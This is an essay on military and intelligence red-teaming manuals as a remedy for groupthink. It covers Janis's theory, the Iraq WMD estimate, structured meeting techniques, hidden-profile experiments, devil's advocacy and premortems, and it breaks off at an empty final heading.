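# Red-teaming manuals as a remedy for groupthink: the UK Ministry of Defence guides, the US Army handbook and Micah Zenko's Red Team

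## What groupthink is, and how the manuals came to cite it

Red teaming is the use of structured critical and creative techniques to challenge a plan or judgement before an organisation commits to it. A separate team may do this, or the planners themselves. Armies have long used mock enemies in training, but since the early 2000s American and British defence institutions have also published manuals that teach staffs to question their own reasoning. The main ones are the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), which replaced guides of 2010 and 2013, and the *Red Team Handbook* of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The handbooks give several reasons for red teaming, one of which is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group's striving for agreement overrides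 its realistic appraisal of alternatives.

### Janis's theory

William Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952 for what he called "rationalized conformity", according to E-International Relations. Janis arrived at his own version during a Yale seminar on the psychology of small groups, while reading about the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine. He set it out in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised the book in 1982. In a passage that the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network reproduces, he writes that members of a small cohesive group keep up their esprit de corps by "unconsciously developing a number of shared illusions and related norms". Because this happens unconsciously, groupthink differs from the obedience of an officer who sees the flaw in a plan and keeps quiet for fear of the general; a victim of groupthink has half persuaded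 themselves that the flaw is not there.

Janis thought three kinds of condition produce groupthink. The group must be cohesive, meaning that its members value belonging to it. The organisation around it must have structural faults: the group is isolated from outside opinion, its leader pushes a favoured solution, it has no settled method for finding and weighing options, or its members have similar backgrounds. The situation must also be provocative, typically because an outside threat puts members under stress and leaves them little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's. Janis thought cohesion alone did no harm, and he expected cohesive groups with good procedures to decide well.

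Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group is invulnerable and its cause moral. Together they explain away warnings, and they hold a stereotyped view of the opponent. They censor their own doubts, take silence for unanimity, and pressure anyone who dissents, while some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest. These symptoms lead to defects in the decision, such as considering only one or two options or making no contingency plan. Anyone reviewing a decision should distinguish the symptoms from the defects, because a hurried or ill-informed group can produce the same defects without groupthink.

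Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 some 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed in Cuba to bring down Fidel Castro, and within three days his forces had defeated them. President Kennedy and his advisers had approved the plan partly because they assumed that, if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to join guerrillas in the Escambray Mountains, which were across about eighty miles of swamp and jungle from the beach. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had written memoranda against the landing but said little in the meetings, and Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and he should not push the matter. Janis compared this and three other fiascoes with two decisions he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Many of the men in the missile crisis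 meetings had also taken part in the Bay of Pigs discussions.

He drew a list of precautions from the contrast. The leader should ask every member to evaluate ideas critically, and should hold back their own preference at the start. The organisation should have more than one group work on the same question, and the group should sometimes split into subgroups. Members should try ideas on trusted colleagues outside the group and bring in experts to challenge the core members. At each meeting, someone should argue against the proposal as devil's advocate, whatever they privately believe. Where a rival is involved, the group should spend substantial time on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions. After reaching a provisional consensus, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting for leftover doubts. Most of what the later manuals teach is recognisable in this list. The separate red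 team combines the independent group and the outside expert, and the UK handbook's advice on running meetings closely follows the rest.

### How far the evidence supports it

Janis chose his main cases because they had ended badly, and he reconstructed the mood of the meetings largely from memoirs and later histories. In a 1993 review titled *Beyond Fiasco*, Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected that most of the support for the theory came from such case studies, and that experiments had seldom tested the whole model and had confirmed only parts of it. James Esser's 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more favourable to the theory but also found that laboratory studies supported only parts of it. Groups whose leaders announced a preference early tended to consider fewer options, but cohesion, which was central to Janis's theory, mostly made little difference. Philip Tetlock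 and colleagues had reached much the same result in 1992 by coding historians' accounts of government decisions. Faults in structure and procedure were associated with striving for agreement, while cohesion and outside threat did not predict it.

The evidence is therefore weak for the full causal chain from cohesion through stress to fiasco, and somewhat stronger for the part about leaders and procedure, which is the part a manual can change. It also follows that a staff should have its thinking challenged even if its members hardly know one another.

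### Red teams and red cells

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a red team by its purpose, which is to subject an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. A red cell takes the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary or some other interested party. It may draft the enemy's likely plan or play the enemy in a wargame. The Ministry remarks that people often confuse the two. If the plan is to hold a bridge, a red cell works out how the enemy would attack it, while a red team asks why the staff thinks the bridge matters and what would change their minds. The confusion matters because a red cell can do excellent work on a plan whose premise is wrong. Specialists who attack computer systems or AI models to expose weaknesses also call their work red teaming, but it is a different activity, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Teaming Quick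 Reference Sheet* (2017) has separate entries for penetration testing and analytical red teaming.

Earlier official usage was looser. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board called surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and boards of independent advisers all red teams, because each deliberately challenges the organisation that sets it up. A sponsor, the senior person who commissions a red team and receives its findings, therefore has to decide which kind of help they want before asking for "a red team".

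### The path into the manuals

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, was also among the first to ask for a manual. Its chairman judged the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". The board's task force recommended a guide to best practice and wanted military colleges to teach and research the subject. Much of its reasoning concerned adversaries, who had become harder for intelligence agencies to understand than the Soviet Union had been. It also argued that recent victories bred complacency, and it wanted red teams to guard against the "social comfort" of accepted assumptions and solutions, which is close to Janis's concern.

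The famous example is the American intelligence agencies' joint estimate, in October 2002, that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On 9 July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the agencies had "suffered from a collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme. The committee called this a "group think" dynamic, crediting the term to Janis, and said it had led analysts, collectors and managers to read ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to ignore or minimise contrary evidence. PBS (2004) reported that the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, repeated the phrase to reporters that day. In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry into the same intelligence identified a similar problem, according to an analysis by BASIC, a security think tank.

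The committee also found that the agencies already had formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions, including red teams and devil's advocacy, but had not used them on Iraq. It thought the presumption was so strong that nobody saw the need. A red-teaming manual can go unused for the same reason, because the people who most need their assumptions challenged are the least likely to ask for it.

UFMCS opened in 2005, partly in response to a wider complaint about how the Army thought. General Peter Schoomaker, then Chief of Staff, saw in the service "the regimentation and institutionalisation of mediocrity", a phrase Jason Begley quotes in his review of *Red Team*, Micah Zenko's 2015 book on red teaming. The school has rewritten its handbook many times. An earlier version, which OODA Loop has published, defined red teaming as a way to avoid groupthink, mirror imaging (the assumption that others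 think as we do), cultural missteps and tunnel vision in plans and operations. By version 9.0, written while General Mark Milley was Chief of Staff, the definition no longer included groupthink. The UFMCS staff now describe red teaming as "a flexible cognitive approach to thinking and planning", tailored to each organisation, and present the handbook as a living reference, not as doctrine.

Groupthink survives in version 9.0 as the target of one of four teaching principles:

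- self-awareness and reflection, which concerns the individual's own beliefs and temperament;
- groupthink mitigation and decision support;
- fostering cultural empathy, or understanding why other groups value different things;
- applied critical thinking, the deliberate testing of arguments, analogies and assumptions.

The chapter on groupthink has six pages and the one on culture has more than twenty, but many of the techniques in the long final chapter also serve to mitigate groupthink.

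The UFMCS staff also use the word differently from Janis. Their chapter mentions the pull towards conformity, but it dwells on hierarchy: juniors who will not contradict the boss, senior people who close off lines of thought, and extroverts who talk while introverts stay silent. These may well be the more common problems in a military staff, but they need a different remedy. The anonymous written comments that the school recommends will bring out a doubt that a captain is afraid to voice, but they won't help if the captain no longer has the doubt, which was the case Janis worried about most.

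### The British editions

The UK Ministry of Defence first published its guide on 28 February 2010, according to the *Red Teaming Handbook* page on GOV.UK, and a second edition followed in January 2013. Both editions belonged to the tradition of using a separate team; the Ministry describes the earlier guide as treating red teaming in terms of independent red teams that aid decision-making. NATO based its own method, "alternative analysis", largely on the 2013 edition, and the *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) from CART, a research centre at the University at Albany, adapts a definition from the 2010 guide. None of these later documents records how much weight the first two editions gave to groupthink.

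In *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), the UK Ministry of Defence said that the third edition, of June 2021, differed significantly from its predecessors by concentrating on a "red team mindset", in which ordinary staff routinely use quick challenge techniques without a separate team. It made this change because formal teams take time to assemble, resources are often too limited for one, and events may move too fast for them. The Ministry offers no evidence that quick techniques used by the planners themselves work as well as outsiders do. Its definition of red teaming still opens with the words "the independent application" of such techniques, but planners who check their own plan are not independent. The handbook has nonetheless found readers outside defence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry holds a copy, and in 2026 the UK Resilience Academy was still recommending it to civilian departments.

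Groupthink takes up about three of the hundred pages in this edition. It appears under "group pressures", one of ten challenges that the UK Ministry of Defence pairs with ten techniques. The Ministry cites Janis's 1982 edition, briefly gives his three conditions and names five of his eight symptoms. One other challenge, being "misguided by others", also concerns social pressure, namely deference to authority and consensus. The remaining eight are mostly errors that a person can make alone, such as confirmation bias, anchoring on a past example, or optimism about how long a job will take.

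The Ministry opens its argument with Iraq, citing four criticisms from the Chilcot Inquiry of 2016, the British public inquiry into the war: the case for war was deficient, officials presented the intelligence with unjustified certainty, the government had not exhausted peaceful alternatives, and planning was "wholly inadequate". The Ministry says there is "a strong argument" that red teaming could have produced a better analysis and outcome, but it does not set that argument out. Its example of groupthink is the energy company Enron, whose executives hid billions of dollars of debt. It classes the Iraq intelligence under authority instead, as a case of officials pressing the agencies for evidence. The Senate committee, however, found no evidence that political pressure had caused the agencies' errors.

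### Was Iraq a case of groupthink?

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought the diagnosis of groupthink, taken literally, was "simply incorrect". Groupthink happens in small, tightly knit groups that take comfort from agreeing, but analysts working in relative isolation did much of the work on Iraq, and many of the groups involved were large, with members who changed over time. Some agencies also dissented. The Department of Energy disputed the claim that Iraq's imported aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, Air Force intelligence disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's drones, and the State Department's analysts doubted the nuclear case. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and groupthink among American analysts is unlikely to explain their belief.

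Jervis himself replied that the committee was using the word colloquially, for general pressures of conformity and mutual reinforcement, and he saw much truth in that. This is a little generous to the committee, which had named Janis and matched the agencies' conduct to several of his symptoms. A better reply is that a small group did control the document at the decisive moment, under time pressure and without outside review, which are among Janis's conditions. Four senior officers on the National Intelligence Council managed the drafting. They had their instructions by 12 September 2002, circulated a draft on the 23rd, held one all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts on the 25th, and saw the estimate approved and printed on 1 October. They skipped the usual panel of outside experts, which the council's vice chairman later said would have been "an amen chorus" because nobody held a different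 view. But nobody has shown that the officers were a close-knit group who suppressed doubts for the sake of harmony, and the printed estimate carried dissenting notes. The evidence establishes that a shared assumption went unexamined, but not that this was groupthink as Janis defined it.

The distinction affects what a red team could have achieved. Jervis agreed that the agencies should have considered alternatives, and noted that no red team or devil's advocate challenged the prevailing view, but he doubted that such a challenge would have changed the estimate. No outside observer, including opponents of the war, had proposed an account of Saddam Hussein's behaviour close to what investigators later found, and the true account fitted the evidence of the time no better than the false one. On this view, a good red team would probably have left the main judgement unchanged but reduced confidence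 in it. That would still have been useful, since unjustified certainty was one of Chilcot's four criticisms, but it is a smaller benefit than the Ministry implies in its guide's opening pages.

The choice of remedy also depends on whether anyone present has doubts. Letting juniors speak first, or sending the leader out of the room, helps when someone does. Hardly anybody did on Iraq, so someone would have had to be assigned to build the opposite case, with the time and access to do it. The CIA did bring in outside contractors to look at the aluminium tubes, but they had one day, saw only what the CIA gave them, and heard from no other agency. The Senate committee counted their work as another example of collective rationalisation.

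## Changing how the planning group itself meets

A planning group can do a good deal to challenge itself without a separate team, mostly by changing who speaks, in what order, and what people write down before anyone speaks. Both handbooks include procedures for this, but neither presents them in the order a chair would use them. The UK Ministry of Defence puts its rule for speaking in turn under information gathering, its remedy for groupthink under decision-taking, and devil's advocacy under planning. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies lists its tools alphabetically. In a real meeting, the leader takes the first step before the meeting starts.

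### Before the meeting

The UK Ministry of Defence advises team leaders not to express a clear preference, especially early on, and to stay away from certain sessions. Both measures are meant to reduce deference, and the first rests on the better-supported part of Janis's theory. Withholding a preference fails if the staff can guess it anyway, for instance from the leader's questions. A commander still has to tell planners the aim and the limits they must work within, but can keep quiet about which option looks best. When the leader is absent, the group may simply defer to the deputy who takes the chair.

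These are two parts of a six-part remedy. The other four are familiar from Janis: every member acts as a "critical evaluator", members take turns as devil's advocate (or better, an outsider does it), members consult trusted people outside the group, and outside experts attend where possible. The Ministry calls all this "mindguarding", an unfortunate name because Janis, in *Groupthink*, uses "mindguards" for members who keep unwelcome information from the rest, a symptom of groupthink. One of his examples is Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, who knew that three officials outside the group strongly objected to the Bay of Pigs plan and did not pass on their objections. UFMCS also uses the word in a bad sense, for senior people who stop a group from following certain lines of reasoning. If a British chair asks an American officer to do some mindguarding, the officer might reasonably take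 it as a request to keep awkward facts from the group.

The contents of the Ministry's list are closer to Janis than its name is. Everything on it except the leader's absence is also on Janis's list, although Kennedy did stay away from some of the missile crisis meetings. The Ministry omits Janis's rival planning groups, subgroups, session on the opponent's warning signals and second-chance meeting. A separate red team or red cell can do some of that work, but a second-chance meeting needs no extra people and almost any staff could hold one.

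The Ministry also shortened the recommendations it kept, dropping details that Janis had included. He wanted leaders to accept criticism of their own judgements, members to report back what outside colleagues had said, and experts to be encouraged to challenge the core members. Under the British version, a planner could talk to a sceptical friend without reporting back to the group. A chair who uses the British list would benefit from restoring these details.

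Janis admitted that his precautions had drawbacks. Open criticism can prolong debate when a crisis needs a quick answer, and it can leave people hurt or angry. Bringing in outsiders increases the risk of leaks. A leader who has held back their own views may end up in a power struggle with the group if it reaches a consensus the leader cannot accept.

### Opening the discussion

The UK Ministry of Defence uses Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s to show why the opening of a meeting matters. Each participant sat on a panel and judged which of three lines matched another in length. The task was easy, but the other panel members were working for the experimenter, and on 12 occasions they all gave the same wrong answer. The Ministry reports that 75% of participants went along with them at least once. This makes conformity look more general than it was, because participants overall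 gave the wrong answer on only about a third of those occasions. Two of Asch's variations are more useful to a chair, because conformity fell sharply when one other panel member gave the right answer or when the participant could write the answer down instead of saying it aloud.

Asch's panels consisted of strangers with nothing at stake, and many of those who conformed knew the answer was wrong. His results therefore apply more to the captain who keeps quiet about a doubt than to one who no longer has it.

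In Think-Write-Share, a UFMCS exercise, the facilitator asks one question and gives everyone a fixed time, five minutes in the school's example, to think and write without censoring themselves before anyone shares. The staff designed it to restrain people who think aloud or grandstand, and to keep the "highest paid person's opinion" from settling the matter. It fails if the notes stay private, because a junior who hears the colonel praise an option can skip the line that criticises it. Collecting unsigned cards before anyone speaks largely prevents this, though in a small staff people may recognise the handwriting. A leading question also spoils the exercise, because if the chair asks how to make the plan work, people are unlikely to write that it shouldn't go ahead.

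The next step is to go round the table under the British rule that "everyone speaks once before someone speaks twice, seniors speak last". The UK Ministry of Defence suggests using the rule for a single round at the start, for a round on each new topic, or for the whole discussion. In the last case, someone keeps a tally, and the order of the juniors changes each round. Anyone may pass. The rule counters deference to rank and stops a few talkers from dominating, and the Ministry adds that juniors often know the subject best. It only works if everyone is called on. According to Janis, at the most crucial Bay of Pigs meeting Kennedy asked members in turn to vote for or against the plan but did not call on Arthur Schlesinger, the one man there he knew had serious misgivings.

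UFMCS has a stricter form of the round, Circle of Voices, for five or six people. After a minute's silence, each person speaks for one minute without interruption. Kennedy's meetings lacked this protection too. He let the CIA's representatives rebut each tentative doubt at once instead of asking whether anyone shared it. Once everyone in the circle has spoken, participants may discuss someone else's idea but may not expand on their own. This rule curbs grandstanding, but it works badly when only one person knows an important fact, because nobody else can explain it. The school also gives inconsistent advice on speaking order. In its instructions for the tool, it tells people not to worry about who goes when, but in its chapter on groupthink it recommends starting with the most junior person, which is safer in a uniformed staff.

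A larger meeting can use 1-2-4-Whole Group. People write down their answers alone, compare them in pairs for about ten minutes, join another pair to make a four, and finally discuss the question as a whole group. This protects people from the influence of the whole room, since a hesitant person at first has to speak to only one colleague. However, each time groups merge, people carry forward what they found useful in the previous conversation, so a fact that one partner thought minor may never reach the whole group. The chair can guard against this by collecting the original notes. The format is also awkward for six people, because three pairs cannot be combined evenly into fours.

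### Voting, and what a secret vote cannot repair

Dot Voting is the UFMCS tool for narrowing a long list. Members write their ideas on cards, and the facilitator shuffles the cards, copies the ideas onto a board, merges those that overlap and numbers the rest. Each member usually gets half as many votes as there are options, plus one (seven votes for twelve options), and marks them as dots on a fresh card. The facilitator decides beforehand whether a member may put several votes on one option. Anonymity removes the pressure to vote with the boss. The UFMCS staff warn that the method fails if options on the list overlap or if members don't understand the voting rules. It can also fail if the group votes too early, a risk they don't mention.

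An invented example shows why. Six planners must choose between options A and B. All six know the same three advantages of A. Option B has six advantages, but each planner knows only one of them, and each knows a different one. Every planner therefore sees A ahead by three to one, although the facts they hold between them favour B by six to three. (For simplicity, all the advantages count equally.)

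If the chair holds a secret ballot at this point, A wins by six votes to none. Secrecy makes no difference, because nobody was hiding an opinion. It may even do harm, because six anonymous votes look like six independent judgements when they mostly reflect the same three facts.

Free discussion helps less than one might expect. Suppose each planner has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. Six people know each advantage of A, so the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Only one person knows each advantage of B, so the chance that it comes up is 30%. On average the group will hear about 2.6 of A's three advantages and 1.8 of B's six, so A still looks better. The planners would have to mention roughly half of what they know for the two averages to be equal.

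Speaking in turn can greatly raise that chance, provided that the chair asks for facts. If the chair asks which option people prefer, the group will hear "A" six times, with the same three reasons. If the chair instead asks what each person knows about either option that the others may not, B draws level after the third speaker and goes ahead after the fourth. B would still come out ahead if two planners passed, but would only tie if three did. Having seniors speak last also helps, because a colonel who opens with praise for A may persuade someone that their one fact about B is not worth mentioning. The vote should come after this round.

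*Improving deliberation* describes a compromise, the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation invented during the Cold War. Participants give their opinions anonymously and independently, and everyone sees them before deliberating. The paper calls this "effectively a secret ballot plus reasons". In the example, the reasons would keep the group from rejecting option B if each planner thought to include the one fact in its favour.

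### What experiments on shared information have found

Psychologists call this arrangement of facts a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The best option was chosen by 83% of groups when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when the information was split so that the best option looked inferior to each member.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps. They asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's information sheet showed the best candidate with three good points and three bad, and the others with four good and only two bad. The students studied their sheets, stated a preference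 in private, handed the sheets in and then met as a group. The results for 135 groups depended heavily on the preferences they started with:

| Starting position | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Split information, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Split information, members disagreed, nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
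| Split information, members disagreed, one was right | 42 | 62% |

The six planners are in the same position as the groups that succeeded 7% of the time. Those groups talked for about 15 minutes on average and brought up 54% of the available information, while the groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71%. In one unanimous group, the members named their preferred candidates, found that they agreed, and chose that candidate without mentioning a single fact. It made no difference to the success rate whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. The experimenters had to sort students by preference, so they could not assign them to groups entirely at random. The results still suggest that a chair who finds the same answer on every card should treat it as a reason to keep the discussion going.

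Telling people that they know different things is not enough either. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told every group that each member had some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and offered a chance to win a music voucher for choosing the right one. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports another experiment in which all members were given the same preferences about what made a good choice and paid financial incentives, and most groups still picked the inferior option.

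A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering more than 3,000 groups. When information was split among members, groups were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than when every member had all of it. Decisions improved as groups mentioned more of their unique information. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) identify the intensity of the discussion and its bias as two things to improve.

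These experiments explain the failure better than they support the handbooks' remedies. In an early test in 1989, Stasser and two colleagues asked some groups to hold back their preferences and review all the relevant facts first. These groups discussed more information, but most of the increase was in facts that everyone already had. A chair should therefore ask directly for information that only one person has, and write it where everyone can see it.

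### Testing the provisional choice

Once the group favours an option, the rest of the British remedy applies. Asking every member to be a critical evaluator is meant to overcome self-censorship, but assigning the role does little by itself. Janis thought Kennedy probably raised more sceptical questions about the Bay of Pigs than anyone else in the room, but the CIA rebutted them instantly and the group stayed docile. The chair should ask who shares a doubt before the plan's author replies to it.

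Outside colleagues and experts address a different pressure, the group's isolation. They are of little use if the group picks people who think as it does. The council that managed the Iraq estimate expected its own outside panel to think as it did. The group can also listen to an outsider and then carry on as before. Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to speak against the invasion, but Janis writes that when Fulbright had finished, the president moved to another agenda item without asking for reactions. The chair could prevent this by having the group answer an outsider's main objection before moving to the next item.

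The two handbooks define the devil's advocate, the best-known of these devices, rather differently. For the UK Ministry of Defence, the advocate counters overconfidence by arguing that a finished plan will fail and explaining why. The Ministry prefers someone who had little part in making the plan, recommends rotating the role, and warns against too adversarial a tone. For UFMCS, the advocate makes the best possible case for an alternative, reviewing evidence the group ignored and looking for new evidence against the group's view. In the six-planner example, an advocate following the British instructions could find several faults in A without learning anything about B. An advocate who had to make the case for B would start out knowing only one of its advantages and would have to ask the other five planners for the rest.

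Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that such techniques improve group decisions, but point out that the benefit may come from the structure they impose and not from the disagreement itself. This distinction hardly matters to a chair who only wants a better decision, but it means a devil's advocate may not be a substitute for someone who really disagrees.

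In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more ideas, and more original ones, than people who faced a devil's advocate. Devil's advocacy could also backfire by prompting people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. The experiments measured the ideas individuals produced, not whether groups decided correctly, so they do not contradict Schwenk. They suggest that assigned dissent is better than none but worse than sincere dissent, perhaps because, as *Improving deliberation* suggests, listeners discount an objection when they know someone was told to make it.

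They also support the UK Ministry of Defence's warning that if a group has a devil's advocate but doesn't take the role seriously, the exercise can increase confidence in a plan "because it has apparently been tested, when in reality it has not". The Ministry cites no study for this, but Janis describes something similar in Lyndon Johnson's circle during the Vietnam War. Johnson's adviser Bill Moyers had doubts about the bombing of North Vietnam, and the president would greet him with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Moyers could object as long as he did not take his doubts outside the group or question its basic assumptions, and the others grew used to his objections.

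A chair should therefore look first for someone who actually doubts the plan. The unsigned cards from the start of the meeting may show whether anyone does. If nobody does, the chair can appoint a devil's advocate, preferably from outside the group, and give them a specific alternative to argue for, access to every planner and enough time to gather evidence. Someone reviewing the decision later should ask what the advocate found and what the group did about it. If the minutes record only that the advocate spoke, the reviewer has no reason to think the plan is sounder as a result.

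## Setting up and running a separate red team

A planning group is still judging its own work, however well it runs its meetings. A separate red team brings in people who did not write the plan, but it uses up time and goodwill, so the sponsor must first decide whether to have one.

### Is a separate team worth it?

The UK Ministry of Defence lists four advantages of an external team. The team's members have no stake in the plan, do not share the planners' biases, see a familiar problem afresh, and may know things the planners don't. However, the planners may resent the team or dismiss its members as inexpert, and a badly managed team may be insensitive. An external team also requires time and people, which led the Ministry to promote quick techniques. Finally, an unscrupulous sponsor may use the team for "hatchet jobs".

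The Ministry reserves separate teams for complex problems that allow time for deliberate work, but gives no other threshold. A reasonable test is whether the decision would be hard to reverse and whether the planners could still change it when the team reports. If either answer is no, the quick techniques for ordinary staff are a better use of time.

The Ministry goes too far in calling outsiders "truly objective". An officer from another branch has often learned the same doctrine as the planners and admires the same commanders. Kardos and Dexter (2017), in *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, written for the Australian defence department's research arm, are more careful. They want red teams to use structured techniques partly to manage their own bias. Their list of biases includes the "bias blind spot", the habit of seeing bias in others but not in oneself, which is a hazard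 for people whose job is to find other people's mistakes.

### The question, the members and the leader

The sponsor sets what the UK Ministry of Defence calls the "exam question", fixes the scope and, where necessary, gives the team authority to do the work. The sponsor must also be ready to act on the findings. A badly chosen question can settle the result in advance. If the sponsor asks how to hold a bridge with fewer troops, the team is not free to conclude that the bridge is not worth holding. The team leader's duties include advising the sponsor on how to use the team, so the leader should ask which conclusions the question excludes before accepting the task.

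Kardos and Dexter advise organisers to settle four things: what they are testing, what they want from the test, how to run it so that the results are meaningful, and what their resources allow. Separating the object of the test from its purpose is useful because a team might examine the same bridge plan to help a general decide whether to approve it or to help the staff decide where to put the reserve, and each purpose would need different techniques. UFMCS expects red teamers to work normally "under charter from organizational leadership". If the charter is in writing, the team can show it to planners who refuse to hand over documents, and a later reviewer can see what the sponsor asked for.

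The UK Ministry of Defence prefers a team formed for one project to a standing team. It allows two to 20 members but thinks four to eight works best and six is ideal. Smaller teams lack variety, while discussion in larger ones is harder to manage and each person contributes less. The Ministry cites no study for these numbers and admits there are no fixed rules.

The British guide calls for both experts in the subject and intelligent people who know nothing about it but can analyse an argument. An engineer will notice that a bridge cannot carry a tank, but may never ask whether the tanks need to cross. An outsider may well ask, but can't judge the planners' answer. The US Army's UFMCS expects members to be "skilled practitioners". The British list of desirable qualities includes attention to detail and imagination but not training in red teaming, so a British team may depend on its leader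 to know the techniques.

The more a team talks to the planners, the better it understands the plan, but the more likely it is to see the plan as they do. The Ministry says a red cell should work apart from its own side's intelligence staff and decision-makers, preferably in another building and with no other duties, because it must not know what the enemy would not know. The leader of a red team, by contrast, must make sure the team gets the information it needs. The contractors whom the CIA asked about Iraq's aluminium tubes were independent but had almost no access, and they were little use as a check.

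A red team can keep some independence and still learn from the planners by working in two stages. Before seeing the plan, members read the question and the underlying evidence, and write down what a good plan would have to deal with. They then read the plan and question the planners. If the team later drops a concern from its list, it should be able to name the fact that changed its mind, not just an officer who argued persuasively.

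The red team leader needs enough standing with the sponsor to be heard, and enough tact to deal with people whose work the team is examining. The Ministry also has the leader select the members, choose the techniques, run group exercises, review the output and probably present it. This gives one person a lot of control, so the rules about leaders holding back and juniors speaking first apply here too.

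### Reviewing assumptions

The Ministry offers red teams a range of structured analytic techniques, which are fixed written procedures for examining evidence, assumptions or alternatives. Some take several hours, and few teams could use them all. The choice depends mainly on what the team is examining. The assumptions review suits a written plan or estimate, the premortem suits a plan nearly ready to carry out, and the analysis of competing hypotheses suits a dispute about what has happened or who did it.

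To review assumptions, the team takes the existing estimate or writes its own description of the situation, covering causes, present state and possible outcomes. It marks the stated assumptions, then looks for unstated ones. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests watching for phrases such as "typically", "experience has shown" and "would have to be". For each assumption, the team asks how confident it is and on what evidence, whether the assumption held in the past but may not now, whether it will expire, and what could make it false. It also asks what would happen to the plan if the assumption were false, what the planners would need to change, and whether any new issue has come up.

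Finally, the team rates each assumption as "supported", "caveated" or "unsupported". For example, a plan may assume that a bridge will carry the brigade's vehicles. If an engineer inspected the bridge last week, the assumption is supported. If the bridge will carry them unless the river floods, the assumption is caveated, and somebody has to watch the river. If the staff only remember crossing the bridge on an exercise, the assumption is unsupported, and they must re-examine it and adjust the plan in case it is wrong.

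The rating does not show how much depends on the assumption. One caveated assumption about a bridge may ruin a plan that could survive three unsupported assumptions about catering, so the team should also record what would happen if each assumption were wrong. The search for telltale phrases has a bigger weakness, because it can only find assumptions that left a trace in the text. Nobody needs to write "experience has shown" about something that everyone takes for granted. Members who know nothing about the subject are useful here because they are the most likely to ask why a sentence is true. The Ministry cites no test of whether such reviews lead to better plans.

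### The premortem

In a premortem, the team assumes that the plan has already failed and works out why. Everyone accepts this during the exercise, so nobody has to defend the plan, whereas planners can argue with a devil's advocate.

The British version begins by defining the failure, such as an aid convoy arriving two days late with its food spoiled. The team then lists the immediate causes, usually two to six, and traces each one backwards. For example, the convoy was late because it had to turn back at a bridge. Its lorries were over the weight limit, which nobody knew because the planners had chosen the route from a map. The team stops there because it has reached a decision in the plan that somebody can change, and it recommends sending an engineer to inspect the route. It then does the same for each of the other causes.

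The premortem procedure has no step for judging how likely each cause is, so a conscientious team can load a plan with precautions against unlikely dangers. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems in the US government, warn that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan or delay the process, and that a plan with very little risk may also have little to gain. They also fear leaks to the press or Congress, and for these reasons have held premortems quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. That may make people more candid, but it means a later reviewer cannot tell whether the premortem changed anything. A short list of changes to the plan, without names, would be a fair compromise.

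The controlled evidence mostly concerns confidence. Collins, in *The premortem*, summarises a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins, in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 influenza under one of five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. This is encouraging if the aim is to make an overconfident staff less certain. But a premortem may also lower confidence in a good plan, and the renewed confidence is justified only if the solutions work.

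Gandhi (2021) tested premortems on people's own predictions and goals, in three studies of 937, 708 and 615 people and a pilot with 85. Participants forecast basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Some conducted a premortem, and the comparison groups included people who did nothing and people who did a "preparade", in which they imagined success. Gandhi concluded from the data that people should be cautious about adopting the premortem until researchers had properly investigated its side effects. The participants were individuals with small personal stakes, so the warning may not apply to a staff planning an operation, and neither may the favourable result from the students.

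The best evidence from real projects comes from EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, which reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The reviewers judged that premortems had greatly improved the project teams' ability to identify risks. However, the site had already singled out the practice as a success before the review, and a team can find more risks without finding the important ones. A premortem takes little enough effort to be worth holding on this evidence, provided that nobody treats it as proof that the plan is safe.

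### Analysis of competing hypotheses

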